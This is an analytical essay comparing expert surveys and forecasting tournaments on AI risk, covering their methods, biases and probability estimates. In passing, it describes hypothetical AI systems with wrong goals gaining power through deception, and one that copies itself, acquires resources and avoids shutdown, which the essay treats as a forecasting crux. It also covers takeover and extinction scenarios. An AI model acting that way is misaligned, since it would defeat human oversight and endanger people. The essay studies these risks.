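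The AI authors surveyed also don't divide neatly into optimists and pessimists. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Most of those who thought bad outcomes more likely gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. In the same survey, 55% of respondents attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Many respondents evidently think both that the danger is real and that the public worries about it for the wrong reasons.

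### Which scenarios deserve concern

AI Impacts also asked 1,345 respondents in 2023 how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years: none, a little, substantial or extreme. In slightly shortened form, from most to least concern, they were:

1. AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes.
2. AI systems manipulate large-scale trends in public opinion.
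3. Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations.
4. AI worsens economic inequality by benefiting certain people disproportionately.
5. AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses.
6. Biased AI systems make unjust situations worse, for instance in hiring.
7. A powerful AI system has its goals set wrongly and causes a catastrophe.
8. People interact less with each other because they spend more time with AI.
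9. Near-full automation of labour leaves most people economically powerless.
10. AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce the human role in decisions.
11. Near-full automation of labour makes it hard for people to find meaning in their lives.

Respondents were most likely to call for substantial or extreme concern about false information (86%), followed by manipulation of opinion (79%), authoritarian control and dangerous groups (73% each), and inequality (71%). In the newest wave, according to Portfolio, false information (83%) and manipulation (77%) still ranked first and second. The two scenarios in which powerful AI has the wrong goals were at 46% and 43%.

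In the same wave, more authors (51%) gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance than rated either wrong-goals scenario a substantial concern, so the concern ratings don't establish that most authors dismiss the centralised account. Some may have thought the worst would come after the thirty-year horizon, or by another route, such as an engineered virus. Some may reserve "substantial concern" for things they expect to happen. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that people might worry about a scenario because it would be disastrous, because it is likely, or both, and the ratings don't distinguish between these reasons.

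The list also mixes the two accounts. Opinion manipulation, inequality and economic powerlessness are all part of the distributed account, at least in its early stages, but the survey describes them as harms in themselves, not as steps towards permanent loss of control. Someone who ranks them highly may never have considered that together they could lead to that loss.

AI authors did not rate autonomous weapons as a separate scenario. Grace and colleagues name these weapons among the topics the survey covered, but they could appear only within broader scenarios, such as a misaligned system that develops weapons or a dangerous group that acquires them. The ratings therefore can't show whether AI authors worry more about weapons that choose their own targets than about deepfakes or rogue AI.

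### Can the numbers bear any weight?

The general question doesn't describe how extinction would happen, so a respondent who can think of no plausible route may still give a small probability to be safe. The version about losing control partly addresses this problem, because it specifies a cause and the results were similar. It still doesn't describe how people would lose control or how that would cause extinction. But if the question described a full scenario, respondents would be estimating the probability of that scenario instead of the total risk.

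O'Donovan and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that such questions assume foresight. Grace gives two replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's method. The first is that, even if every individual estimate is poor, the survey disproves the frequent claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. The second is that guessing is unavoidable, because a government that rushes or restricts a technology is already betting on how the future will go. She suggests treating the forecasts as rough estimates that call for more careful analysis, and does not claim that they are reliable.

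The first reply is fully convincing. The second justifies asking the question but doesn't show how reliable the answers are, and there is reason to doubt that people mean the small probabilities they write down. In a separate study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked, and were much lower when the graduates first saw example odds of other rare events. AI authors work with probabilities and may be less easily swayed. AI authors who had thought more about AI risk also gave higher estimates of extremely bad outcomes, whereas one would expect lower estimates if practice in thinking about rare events brought the numbers down. But AI Impacts did not repeat the example-odds experiment on its own respondents, so the size of this effect among researchers is unknown.

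### Who chose to answer

Of the authors AI Impacts contacted, 15% responded in 2023 and 10% in the newest wave. If worried researchers were much more likely than others to respond, the survey would overstate concern in the field.

To reduce this bias, AI Impacts wrote to every author whose address it could find, rather than letting the survey spread among friends, and paid people to take part. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few of them quit when extinction came up. Some 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering any questions, but they could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction.

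Women responded to the survey at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited. People who had taken their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate. They expected HLMI sooner and gave higher probabilities of extinction, so a balanced sample would have produced slightly earlier HLMI forecasts and slightly higher extinction probabilities.

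Among respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, Grace and her colleagues found a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as in the full sample. The overall figure therefore wasn't produced by people already deeply worried about AI. But an answer from someone who "can't remember thinking about this" is a first impression, and many of the answers behind the 5% median may be first impressions too.

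None of these checks reaches the other 85%. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The median for everyone AI Impacts contacted would be about 5% as long as roughly 49% of the people who didn't respond would have said the same:

0.15 × 58% + 0.85 × 49% ≈ 50%

If the true share among them were lower than that, the median would drop below 5%. A difference of nine points between those who answered and those who didn't would be enough. A few enthusiasts from the AI safety community could not produce a gap that large, but it might arise if many researchers who were less worried about AI felt the survey was not worth their time. The median would probably fall to 2% or 3%, not to zero, so the finding that many AI authors take the possibility seriously would still hold.

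Surveys of AI authors might also produce earlier dates than the evidence warrants. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. People rarely build a career on a technology they expect to stall, so this bias could remain even if every author responded.

AI Impacts compares its method favourably with that of O'Donovan and colleagues, whose survey had a 4% response rate and apparently excluded 20% of completed answers. AI Impacts does have higher response rates, but its point about exclusions is weaker now that its newest survey has dropped 23% of its own replies, although for a stated reason.

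### The same question in a different room

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median answer from the audience at the Harvard event fell in the 40% to 60% band. The AI authors' median in 2023 was 5%, a wider gap than the one between the two groups' means.

The Harvard version of the question added "unimpeded" in brackets, which presumably led people to imagine unrestrained AI progress. It also offered bands, whereas AI Impacts let people type any number, so an attendee who ticked 40–60% might have meant 41%. But even 40% is eight times the AI authors' median from 2023 and four times their median from December 2024. The passage of time can't explain much of that difference unless AI authors have also changed their minds dramatically since then.

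AI Impacts' changes to the question wording never moved the median above 10%, so most of the remaining gap between its results and the Harvard figure probably comes from differences in who answered.

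## Which risks researchers find most pressing in the near term

A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may expect quite different harms from AI in the next few years. Two studies published in 2026 address these near-term harms more directly. O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London (UCL), asked thousands of researchers an open question and sorted the replies afterwards. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study from a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, gave 272 specialists a fixed list of 24 risk domains and asked how much harm each would do by 2030.

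### One worry per researcher

The UCL team collected 43,325 AI papers that had appeared online between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed 99,516 of their authors, chosen at random. The unpaid survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. Its reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started it. About 5.3% finished, and the final analysis uses 4,260 responses, from 4.3% of the people invited. The drop from 5.3% to 4.3% is apparently due to some people not ticking a consent box, which would explain the exclusions that AI Impacts complained about.

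Of the 4,260 respondents, 3,718 replied to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team first tried software that groups texts by topic, found it unhelpful and read the answers instead. One researcher sorted a tenth of them and came up with 65 labels. After discussion, the team settled on 51 and applied them to all the answers, giving some answers two or three labels.

| Code | Share of answers |
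|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
| General societal impacts | 5.2% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy; performance; regulation; alignment and control | 4.0% each |
| Power concentration | 3.9% |
| Inequality; black box (AI that nobody can explain) | 3.8% each |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

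About thirty less common categories of answers follow. For example, 1.0% of researchers named the fear that progress will stall, the same share that named human disempowerment.

No single worry dominates, and the order in the middle of the table means very little. Bias is eighth and existential risk is sixteenth, but only about 40 of the 3,718 answers separate them. The sample's gender balance also affects the order. Women were twice as likely as men to name bias (8% against 4%), but 81% of respondents were men. With equal numbers of men and women, bias would reach about 6% and move up to fifth.

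### Splitting and merging the codes

How high a worry ranks depends on how finely the team divided the subject into codes. The single code "malicious use" covers misuse by criminals, armies and companies. If the team had split it into three codes and the answers had divided evenly among them, each would have had about 3.5%, level with existential risk. Fears about very advanced AI, by contrast, are spread over several codes. For example, the team coded one respondent's warning that AGI is approaching and "we are not ready in terms of safety" as "safety", not as "existential risk" or "alignment and control".

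The shares in the full list add up to about 137%, so some answers had more than one code. Adding the shares of merged codes can therefore count the same answer more than once, which makes the sums below upper limits. The true share for a group could be as low as that of its largest single code. The groupings are one reasonable choice among many.

| Merged group | Codes included | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
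| How people use AI | Malicious use, misuse, overuse, uncritical use | 26.8% |
| Money and power | Power concentration, inequality, profit-driven development, tech companies | 13.0% |
| Misunderstanding | Public understanding, hype, expert understanding, attributing human traits to AI | 12.6% |
| Information | Misinformation, manipulation, low-quality content, inability to tell AI from people | 12.5% |
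| Very advanced AI | Alignment and control, existential risk, advanced AI, safety, disempowerment | 12.0% |
| Work | Jobs, deskilling, creativity | 10.4% |

For the first group, O'Donovan and colleagues give the true figure, nearly 25%, so overlap removed only about two percentage points. Merging all the codes by a similar rule is fairer than merging only some or none, and it puts very advanced AI close behind three other groups and well behind worries about how people use the technology. Quoting the 3.4% alone would suggest that hardly anyone cares about loss of control, while merging only the five codes for very advanced AI would make it look like researchers' leading worry if the overlap there is similarly small.

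How a question is asked affects the results as much as how the answers are coded. The same researchers also ticked items on a list of ways AI could harm people's lives, taken from a British public survey. Their top three were disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. In the open question, only 4.0% had mentioned privacy, 1.2% security and 1.1% the sources of training data. Many people evidently agree that a harm is real when they see it on a list, but would not have named it as their greatest worry.

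### Do researchers see AI as a normal technology?

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. They take the phrase from Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly and remain controllable by ordinary means.

Even among researchers who think AGI is inevitable, most named a concern other than existential risk or alignment. About 5% of them named existential risk, compared with 1% of those who disagree, and the figures for alignment seem to be much the same. They were less likely to name hype, at 2% compared with 10% of those who don't think AGI is inevitable. The survey also found that researchers were generally optimistic, with 87% saying AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks and 9% saying the risks are greater.

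The open question asked people what worries them, which doesn't show what kind of technology they think AI is. Someone can expect superintelligence in 2040 and still worry more about who will own it. One respondent, whose reply the team coded under jobs, warned of mass unemployment because "this time there may be no way out", since AI may replace white-collar work entirely. That respondent clearly doesn't think AI resembles earlier technologies. About half of the sample thought AGI was inevitable.

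When AI researchers could name only one worry in the summer of 2024, most chose something that people do with AI or something that current systems already do. Their answers were published about twenty months later. The answers are compatible with the probabilities that AI Impacts collected, and with a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, which O'Donovan and colleagues cite. In that survey, the largest group (41%) saw both high risks and high benefits.

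### Three rounds and five levels of harm

The Delphi study asked experts to estimate amounts of harm rather than say how worried they were. Its 272 panelists came from 37 countries and answered from September to November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. At least one panelist raised an estimate between rounds after reading other experts' arguments that competing developers cutting corners could cause severe harm. The survey pre-filled each person's earlier answers, which saved them time but made it easy to leave the answers unchanged.

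Experts each divided 100 points per risk among five levels of harm it might cause in the next five years. MIT FutureTech, which ran the study, defines the levels for ten types of harm, and shortened definitions for three of them appear here.

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2. Minor | None, but serious injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
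| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

If a risk could cause several types of harm, experts had to use the highest level that any of those harms reached. This makes level 3 easy to reach, since it requires only one death anywhere in the world within five years. One panellist gave no points to minor harm for this reason, citing suicides in which a chatbot had played a part.

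Each expert did this twice for every risk, once under each of two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, governments and organisations continue their present practices but add no new measures against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make sensible, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

To rank the risks, the researchers turned each set of points into a single score, the expected severity:

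expected severity = (1 × p₁) + (2 × p₂) + (3 × p₃) + (4 × p₄) + (5 × p₅)

Here p₁ is the probability of negligible harm, p₂ of minor harm, and so on. In the example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an expert assigns the five levels probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%. The score is 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.25 = 2.55, and the chance of substantial harm or worse is 30% + 15% + 5% = 50%.

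The formula treats all steps up the scale as equal, although one step can mean ten thousand times as many deaths. A risk that is certain to do substantial harm scores 3.0, and so does a risk with an even chance of negligible or catastrophic harm. The first will kill at most 99 people if the harm is physical, and the second has a 50% chance of killing more than a million. A ranking by expected severity is useful for someone who cares about the whole range of harm, but it can hide the worst risks.

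### The five highest scores

These five risks have the highest expected severity under business as usual. The last column gives the chance of catastrophe with mitigations. The figure for false information in that column comes from *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, an article on the trade news site PPC Land.

| Risk | Panellists claiming expertise | Expected severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | With mitigations |
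|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 7% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can deceive, persuade, hack, design weapons or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI as a weapon. "Competitive dynamics" is the race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems.

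The intervals overlap so much that the order within the table is uncertain. The researchers calculated them by drawing many random samples from the panel and measuring how much the average changed. The intervals therefore indicate how much the result might differ with another group of similar experts, but not whether such experts are right.

All these percentages are means, so a worried minority can raise them considerably. The study reports that experts differed most over this part of the scale. One expert, for instance, put the chance of a catastrophe from governance failure at 40%, because weak regulation lets other harms happen.

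Ranking the risks by their chance of catastrophe would change the list. AI misalignment is not among the "five most severe risks" in the table, but experts put its chance of catastrophe at about 17%, higher than for false information. They also gave 17% for environmental harm from data centres' use of energy and materials, according to PPC Land.

### What mitigations would change

Pragmatic efforts lowered the expected severity of every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The chance of catastrophe fell most, in percentage points, for risks that started high. Experts may have thought these risks were easier to reduce, but a risk at 21% also has more room to fall than one at 11%.

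Comparing proportional reductions solves part of that problem. The chance of catastrophe fell by more than half for competitive dynamics, nearly half for misalignment, a little over two-fifths for dangerous capabilities and for weapons, about two-fifths for power centralisation, and less than a third for environmental harm. The large effect on competition makes sense, because a rule that applies to all developers removes much of the reward for cutting corners. Power centralisation is harder to reduce because, as one panellist pointed out, the organisations that build AI are also best placed to profit from it.

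Five risks stayed above 10% even with mitigations: dangerous capabilities, weapons, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. All 24 risks stayed at 5% or more. However, the survey described the mitigations in a single sentence, so experts may have imagined very different policies, from voluntary promises to an international treaty with inspections. The reductions are best read as general optimism about policy rather than forecasts for any particular law.

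### Misalignment beside multi-agent risks

Of the 24 categories, misalignment and multi-agent risks come closest to the centralised and distributed accounts. According to the definitions reproduced in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, misalignment means AI acting against human goals, possibly using deception or manipulation to gain power. Multi-agent risks come from interactions between AI systems, and include conflict, collusion and failures that spread from one system to the next.

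Experts gave misalignment a 9% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 with mitigations in place. Their figure for multi-agent risks was between 5% and 10%, since no risk fell below 5% and only the five above stayed over 10%. The panel therefore considered the two risks roughly as likely as each other, and neither negligible. The groups of raters were also similar in size, with 125 panellists claiming expertise in misalignment and 109 in multi-agent risks.

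The misalignment figure does not directly measure support for either account, because the definition of misalignment is not limited to a single system. One panellist expected the next five years to bring a growing number of narrow AI systems, each pursuing its own target, such as profit or user engagement, rather than a single superintelligence. The panellist thought this would cause many smaller failures, and so put less weight on the extreme outcomes. This is a distributed scenario, but it counts towards the misalignment figure. Another expert expected leading models to manage software tasks of 40 to 80 hours by 2030, enough for a misaligned agent to carry out a long cyberattack on essential services. That forecast now looks cautious, as METR had already estimated by the spring of 2026 that one model could manage tasks of 16 hours or more with a 50% success rate. A third expert doubted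 that AI has goals of its own at all.

Other parts of both accounts fall under different categories on the list. A small group using obedient AI to seize control would come under power centralisation, but that category also includes unfair distribution of AI's benefits, a much milder problem. The gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe would be split among loss of human agency, inequality and unemployment, governance failure, and competitive dynamics. Adding up the categories for each account would count some scenarios several times and miss others.

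IDM quotes a written comment from one expert on the panel, who imagined 100 or 200 linked agents operating across three continents and asked who would be able to audit them. Work on interactions between agents also scored consistently highly in *Expert Survey* (2025), which ranked areas of AI reliability and security research by multiplying importance by tractability (how much progress is possible). An area can therefore outrank a more important one if it is more tractable, so a high score means that research looks worthwhile, not that the danger is especially great. Eight areas rated as highly important scored poorly on tractability because experts didn't think two years and $10 million would achieve much.

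### Why 18 risks at 10% do not make 85%

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. It is tempting to combine them. If each had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%

The risks are not independent, though, and some overlap. An AI system that helps terrorists make a virus would count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competitive dynamics and governance failure mostly cause harm by making other risks more likely. If all 18 categories described the same event, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 10%, not 85%.

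Shared causes have a similar effect even when the catastrophes are separate. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI advances quickly while regulation fails, and that each of the 18 risks then has a 46% chance of ending in catastrophe. Otherwise each has a 1% chance. Every risk still has an overall chance of

(20% × 46%) + (80% × 1%) = 10%

In the bad case, at least one catastrophe is almost certain. In the good case, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^18, or about 17%. The total is roughly

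(20% × 100%) + (80% × 17%) ≈ 33%

Nobody knows how strong such links are, and the panel didn't estimate the combined risk. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports the researchers' warning not to add the figures together. But the panel's figures imply that the chance of at least one catastrophe is 21.5% or higher, because it can't be lower than the chance of the most likely one.

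### A low bar for catastrophe

A loss of $100 billion would be serious, but it is less than a thousandth of the world's annual economic output, and the scale places it alongside the deaths of more than a million people. American government agencies commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At that rate, a million deaths would be valued at over $10 trillion, more than a hundred times the financial threshold.

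The team knew the categories were uneven. They first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial with six experts because some risks, such as cybercrime, already cost more than that every year. The change left the scale with no level for a loss of $50 billion. They also suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

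The scale also does not make clear whether small losses add up. One panellist thought it would be extremely hard to keep the cost of biased AI below $20 billion a year. That is $100 billion over five years, so experts could call discrimination a catastrophe if they added up the losses, but not if they were thinking of a single disaster. Another panellist asked whether to count all the harm from a biased medical test or only the harm beyond what the best alternative would have caused. The same question applies to environmental harm, where AI adds to damage that was already happening.

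The 21.5% covers large financial losses as well as deaths, so it is much less alarming than the same figure for a million deaths would be. Nobody can work out how much of it concerns deaths without knowing which type of harm each expert had in mind. Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, said that a 10% chance of catastrophe would be intolerable in nuclear power or aviation. That is true of a 10% chance of mass death, but less clearly true when a large financial loss would also count. The study also describes its percentages as beliefs, not measured frequencies. Forecasters in tournaments that set the threshold at hundreds of millions of deaths have given far lower probabilities. The study calls its results broadly consistent with estimates on forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but this allows up to a tenfold difference, and a true value of 2% would call for a different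 response from one of 20%.

### Specialists judging their own subject

The team invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' recommendations, and 163 of them took part. Other panellists came through professional networks or put themselves forward. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for a long study of AI risks are probably more worried than those who don't. Only nine panellists reported working for a leading AI company, and 79% of those who gave a region lived in North America or Europe.

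Experts also rated only the risks they said they knew about, which is reasonable because few people understand both biological weapons and labour markets. But people who think a danger is large are more likely to specialise in it, which may have raised all the estimates. It could also distort comparisons between risks if some fields attract more anxious people than others. Environmental harm had the fewest raters, 34, so a few very high answers could have produced much of its 17% figure.

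In a separate vote, which offers a partial check, everyone saw all 24 risks and could choose up to three that worried them most for 2025 to 2030.

| Top concern | Share of experts choosing it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

About a quarter of the experts chose weapons as one of their three risks, twice the 12.5% expected if they had picked at random. Weapons, power centralisation and dangerous capabilities ranked high both in this vote and in their own specialists' severity ratings, so their high severity scores don't seem to come only from people who work on them. Overreliance on AI ranked twentieth in severity but eighth in the vote. Non-specialists may overrate it, or the severity scale may not capture a slow loss of skill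 and judgement well.

As in the UCL survey, splitting related risks into separate options affects the ranking. "Disinformation and influence" covers deliberate campaigns, while "loss of consensus reality" covers people who see only what fits their beliefs and no longer agree on basic facts. As many as 43.7% of experts could have chosen at least one of the two, depending on how many chose both, and a combined option would probably rank first.

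According to PPC Land, 18% of the experts in this vote chose misalignment. That figure may be wrong, because the same article lists fraud as the top concern, while the study lists weapons and cyberattacks. If it is right, the AI risk specialists on the panel and the general AI researchers in the UCL survey gave misalignment surprisingly similar shares of their answers. Only 4.0% of the UCL researchers named alignment and control, but each panelist had three choices, so 18% of experts is about 6% of all votes. In the UCL survey, alignment and existential risk together make up 5.4% of all codes (7.4 of 137 percentage points). The comparison is rough, because the categories don't match exactly and the surveys took place more than a year apart.

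### Two years or ten

The UCL question had no time limit, and the Delphi study's limit was five years. For the World Economic Forum's Global Risks Report 2026, more than 1,300 experts and leaders rated the severity of global risks, from wars to extreme weather, over both the next two years and the next ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th for the next two years and fifth for the next ten, the biggest rise of any risk. Misinformation and disinformation fell from second to fourth.

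Most of the respondents are not AI researchers, and each risk's rank depends on how they rate the others. AI could rank higher in the longer term partly because respondents expect today's trade conflicts to fade. The list also counts misinformation and cyber insecurity separately from AI, although AI contributes to both. The same respondents ranked AI very differently for the two periods, but this is not inconsistent, since someone may reasonably think that false information will do more damage before the next election and that AI systems will do more within a decade.

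Time limits affect the two main studies in the same way. The Delphi panel considered only the period up to September 2030, so an expert who was sure that misaligned superintelligence would arrive in 2035 had to leave that disaster out of both the probability estimates and the vote.

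## Forecasting tournaments and panels: dates and probabilities compared

After 2030, people can compare the Delphi panel's estimates with events, though they may still disagree about whether some of the harms on its scale occurred. Organisers of forecasting tournaments try to prevent such disputes by specifying in advance what must happen, and by what date, for the answer to be yes. They score the forecasts once that date has passed and often pay for accuracy.

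Predictions without such rules are hard to check. The Forecasting Research Institute quotes Elon Musk as writing in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. Musk named no test, so his supporters and critics can still disagree about whether it happened. By contrast, forecasters in 2022 estimated when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Their estimates were easy to check once AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025.

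A common scoring rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Someone who gives an event a 10% chance gets a penalty of 0.01 if it doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. Forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. But the rule barely separates small probabilities. If the event doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 1% gets a penalty of 0.0001 and one who said 0.01% gets practically none, so years without a catastrophe would do little to show which of them had the better estimate.

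### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran this tournament from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT came out. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in fields relevant to existential risk. Over four stages, they made forecasts, worked in teams, read each other's reasons and revised their answers. Prizes went to participants whose written reasons helped others forecast more accurately.

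A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humans would die within five years. Extinction meant a human population below 5,000. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
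| Extinction | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Both groups answered identical questions, so differing definitions can't explain the gap between their estimates. The experts' probability of catastrophe by 2100 is nearly six times the other group's, and their probability of extinction by then is about eight times as high.

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% versus 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. When participants divided an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks, both groups gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters' estimates of its risk were low.

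Part of the gap could come from different expectations about when AGI will arrive. After the tournament, participants estimated the risk on the assumption that AGI existed by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it, so most of the disagreement would remain if the two groups agreed about dates.

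Much of the remaining debate was about whether AI could kill nearly everyone. Sceptical participants argued that the logistics would be extremely hard, that an AI would gain little by hunting down the millions of people who live in remote places, and that people would defend themselves. Others replied that AI systems might improve themselves until they found a way, and might need to succeed only once. Some teams also discussed a scenario in which AI systems fight each other for resources and people die as a side effect.

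Both thresholds count only deaths, so the tournament provides very little information about the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which most people could survive.

### Scoring a forecast for 2100

The institute could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so for dates after 2030 it used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and those who came closest scored highest. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure gave catastrophe by 2100 a 3% chance, a quarter of the figure for AI experts as a whole.

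The top fifth was only five people, so this is weak evidence that better judges of evidence are less worried. Superforecasters also outscored experts mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, while both groups predicted the experts' forecasts about equally well. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

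Four months of discussion changed neither side's views much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence as ideal reasoners would. It is less puzzling if they were looking for support for what they already believed, on questions where events would not soon prove them wrong. The strongest believers in AI risk did make especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

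The make-up of the groups may also matter. According to readers' comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading threat. Some participants also blamed the format. One described a dozen mostly anonymous teammates, hasty notes, and feedback so late that he had forgotten his own reasoning.

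### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

In April and May 2023, the institute ran a smaller follow-up project on AI risk alone. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes it as an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and the other eleven were concerned experts whom the institute found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31.

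Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to an outside development, the attention AI risk had received after the release of GPT-4.

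The institute chose these people because they disagreed strongly, so the gap doesn't show how far apart typical experts are. The lack of movement in their views isn't very unusual either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* covers scientists who had taken part in adversarial collaborations on other subjects. About 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated".

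The two groups probably did not disagree mainly because of misunderstanding, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. They also agreed that AI would become very capable. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

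Rosenberg and colleagues trace this to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group reasoned from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and trusted arguments with several theoretical steps more than the sceptics did. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to argue for it from theory. Another replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. Both points seem right to me, but neither is enough to determine the probability.

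The two groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered a thousand years and a wider range of harms: extinction, the loss of half the population, or very low human well-being. The concerned group's median estimate was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. The concerned group put most of their probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs across the millennium. Many sceptics also found their own estimates for this century worrying, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

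### Which questions could close the gap

The participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers, mostly due by 2030, would change people's estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would be the kind of real-world demonstration that sceptics wanted, while several years of progress without one would reassure the concerned group. On average, the answer should narrow the gap for the median pair of opponents by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

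That seems a poor return, but there is a mathematical reason for it. People who reason consistently can't expect new evidence to move them in a particular direction, because if they did, they should have moved already. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the size of a useful crux with a concerned participant whose estimate is 25%. She gives the crux a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7%:

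(20% × 6.2%) + (80% × 29.7%) = 25%

The same holds for her opponent. So if both give the crux the same chance of happening, they should expect the gap between their forecasts to stay the same on average, unless the sceptic might end up the more worried of the two. They can expect a question to bring them closer only if they disagree about how likely each answer is. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about the next few years of AI and disagreed only about the rest of the century, so there are few such questions to find.

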